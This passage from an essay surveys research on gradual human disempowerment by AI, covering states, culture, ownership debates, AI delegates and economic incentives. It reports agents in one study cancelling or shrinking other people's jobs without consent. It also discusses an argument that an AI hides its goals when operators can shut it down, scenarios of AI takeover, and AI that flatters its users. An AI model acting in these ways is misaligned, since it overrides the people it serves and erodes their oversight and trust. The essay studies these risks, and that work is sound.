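Culture could drift too. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves tended to die out. If AI systems produce most news and entertainment and keep people company, ideas can spread whether or not they are good for anyone. Conversations with AI have already changed voters' preferences on contested issues, in research by Bai and colleagues cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).

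Much of the argument about the state is the same as Drago and Laine's intelligence curse. Irwin and colleagues also worry that governments could lose their reasons to look after citizens, and want them to pass token taxes before that happens. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a less visible route to disempowerment, in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Citizens would keep their votes, but they might no longer understand the laws well enough to object to them. Officials might come to regard human judgement as a delay or a security risk.

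People normally use one of these systems to repair another. If firms stop paying wages, for example, voters can demand a tax on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect such repairs to get harder as all three systems weaken together:

1. AI companies spend some of their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
2. A government that relies on those companies for revenue and military strength hesitates to restrain them.
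3. People who get their news, advice and company from AI become less inclined to ask for restraint.
4. Looser rules then speed up automation, which makes the companies richer still.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that human disempowerment could become permanent and might end in extinction, because people need land, energy and other resources that AI systems could put to other uses. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has a concrete plan for preventing this.

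The paper describes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how strong they are or when they would take effect. Oil states offer some evidence about how governments act when they don't need their citizens' work, but no society has tested the claim about culture.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, as if nobody would resist. People might react before the technology even arrives, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. Jedlička calls a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity". The objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it offers little comfort, because resistance could lead to better laws or to a conflict that wrecks the institutions people need for taxing AI.

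### If people still owned the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects more directly that if wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Their AI advisers could invest for them as skilfully as any AI system could invest for itself. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among them could push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%.

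Davidson accepts that few people would own much, so expects power to become extremely concentrated rather than everyone to lose control. Davidson roughly guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in comments on the post that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and that people would depend on the state more without wages. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Another reply was that somebody who loses their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. That seems right, and it applies to a basic income as much as to shares.

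Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership would keep giving people control. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say over how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their power through force rather than gradual drift. Parliament's side beheaded one and drove out another, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. On this view, if AI systems gained power the same way, it would be an ordinary violent takeover. The commenter is right about the history, but the example still shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

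Davidson also doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would give up power if truthful AI advisers warned them in time, since there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. Defenders of the paper replied in the comments that political leaders often choose bad advisers today, even when good ones are available. They added that some leaders might knowingly let their AI take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and influence until then, and that rivals would have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

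Davidson suggests the warnings could also fail if customers prefer AI that flatters them. Companies might then stop selling truthful AI and end up deceiving themselves as well.

Much of this dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit's argument is meant to hold even if AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. Kulveit agrees that the argument would fail if AI pursued what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Most difficult cases lie between these two kinds of alignment. If a government's AI systems obeyed the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed.

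Whether money belongs to a few hundred owners or to an AI matters less to a household without shares than the debate suggests. The household would find it almost as hard to get money from the owners as from the AI, although a government could at least tax the owners.

Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to respond, with much better AI to help them. This argument is more convincing for income than for influence. Falling wages appear in official statistics within months, but no statistic measures how much influence people have over their government, and people who have lost influence are less able to respond.

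### When each person has their own agent

AI that advises and acts for people could work for each person separately. Paliskara and colleagues tested how well that works when people have to share something. They mainly compared a single AI agent serving everybody with a separate agent for each person, where the agents could message each other. They ran up to five AI models through 77 scenarios in four settings, normally 20 times for each scenario and arrangement.

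In the first setting, researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but only 100 million are available. Each researcher tells an agent about deadlines and what would happen if a job didn't finish. The best plan is to complete the most valuable jobs and drop the rest. In the other settings, programmers try to get their fixes into a shared project before a deadline, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups order food or book trips together.

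The table shows how close two Claude models came to the best possible result. The clinic figures are for patients whose details arrived over several calls.

| | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers' deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

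In the food and travel setting, one user asked for something specific, such as to pay more so that others could pay less. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

The teams failed in different ways. In the computing setting, agents spent tokens on jobs that never finished, and many did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference than in runs of the same scenario without it.

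In the food and travel setting, agents often placed the order too early. In at least 94% of runs, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. When the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they repeated the runs without this change.

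Other fixes worked even better. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95% across all the scenarios when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before the call ended. The single agent reached 84% without those instructions. Teams of programmers' agents also did better than the single agent once they knew which fixes mattered most and which one to drop.

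These results show that loyal agents don't automatically produce a good outcome for the group. But most of the failures look like poor organisation rather than a conflict of interest that no agreement could settle. The fixes relied on someone with authority over the whole group, such as a clinic that sets booking rules. Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents that meet in the outside world may have no such authority over them. A country has a government, but that might be the institution people need their agents to challenge.

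### AI that represents ordinary people

Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless recommend AI delegates that could speak for people and keep up with automated decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that such systems could take part in lawmaking on behalf of people who lack the capacity to do so themselves. Laws might then follow people's interests more closely than elections every few years allow. The paper also proposes using the law to protect human participation from competitive pressure.

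In a later post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that delegates would help but would not be enough, because companies and governments would have them too. Somebody who sues a large company today faces a bigger legal team, but its lawyers are human too, so the smaller side can sometimes outwit them. In future, a person's cheap AI system might face one that uses thousands of times as much computing power. Companies could also make their agents share information and work towards one goal, while citizens' agents would have millions of different goals. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state that was on their side.

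AI delegates could also weaken the people they speak for. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* warns that citizens who let AI form their opinions may become less able to reason for themselves. It recommends that AI offer several options instead of one, and that people check what the AI writes and remain free not to use AI at all. These safeguards would take up some of the time that delegates are supposed to save.

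### Limits on concentrated control

Delegates would offer little protection if they all came from the companies they were supposed to stand up to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in one company's model could cause the same mistake in thousands of firms at once, whereas human employees tend to make different mistakes.

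*Participatory AI* (2025) proposes governing AI like a public utility. Workers would own the AI tools they use, and communities would govern the systems that affect civic life. This goes further than the Sanders bill, which would give votes to a commission in Washington. The paper's proposal would make it harder for a few owners to ignore everyone else.

But spreading control makes it harder to agree on restraint. Davidson expects leaders to agree more easily because there are few leading AI companies and states. With a hundred AI developers, any agreement to keep people involved in decisions would need all of them to sign, and each would have a reason to cheat. A government could reduce this problem by setting the same rules for every developer in the country, although it couldn't bind developers abroad.

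### Property rights for AI systems

Some writers would give AI systems more legal power. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that an AI whose goals differ from its operator's has a reason to hide its goals if the operator can shut it down or change it at will. With legal rights, it could pursue harmless goals openly. Assadi makes a different argument, that AI systems with property would want to keep the legal system working.

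*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AI and responds to the objection that they would speed up human disempowerment. Governments could tax these corporations and give the money mainly to people who lost their jobs. High taxes might also discourage work less among AI systems than among humans, because AI systems may not value leisure. People would keep the right to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

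Kulveit and colleagues would limit AI systems' ownership of assets instead. Part of their argument is that voting might lose its force once people had little economic power, so the right to vote is a weak answer to them. In the formula above, property rights for AI would raise $\zeta_K$ and $\zeta_{AI}$, and households would need larger transfers to compensate. Property rights might still be worthwhile if they prevented a violent conflict, but nobody has shown that an AI system with property would be more honest than one without it.

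### Changing the incentives first

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start with the economy instead of the technology. They argue that companies competing for growth and profit will build AI that pursues growth and profit, even if people need something else. They call this the economic alignment problem. Their argument draws on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of a larger GDP.

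They propose replacing optimising with satisficing, which means stopping once a result is good enough. An AI managing a fishery could aim for 1,000 tonnes a year instead of the largest possible catch. They would also cap resource use, because efficiency alone often fails to reduce the total. If a chip halves the energy used per task but people run three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by half. Finally, they would treat AI as a commons, a resource people share and govern together, and would favour tools that help people do their own work over agents that act independently.

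Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, O'Neill and colleagues expect competition to produce harmful results even when AI does what its operators want. They also expect that mass unemployment would call for a wealth tax and a basic income. Those would be harder to fund if the economy stopped growing, because taxpayers would have to give up some of their existing income rather than part of an increase.

Competition between countries is also an obstacle. A government that capped data centres or insisted on tools instead of agents might lose investment and military strength to one that didn't. O'Neill and colleagues' proposals would therefore need something like the international agreement that Trammell and Patel want for taxing capital. But a country could adopt some of these proposals without giving up growth. For example, it could favour AI that helps people work, as Drago and Laine also recommend.
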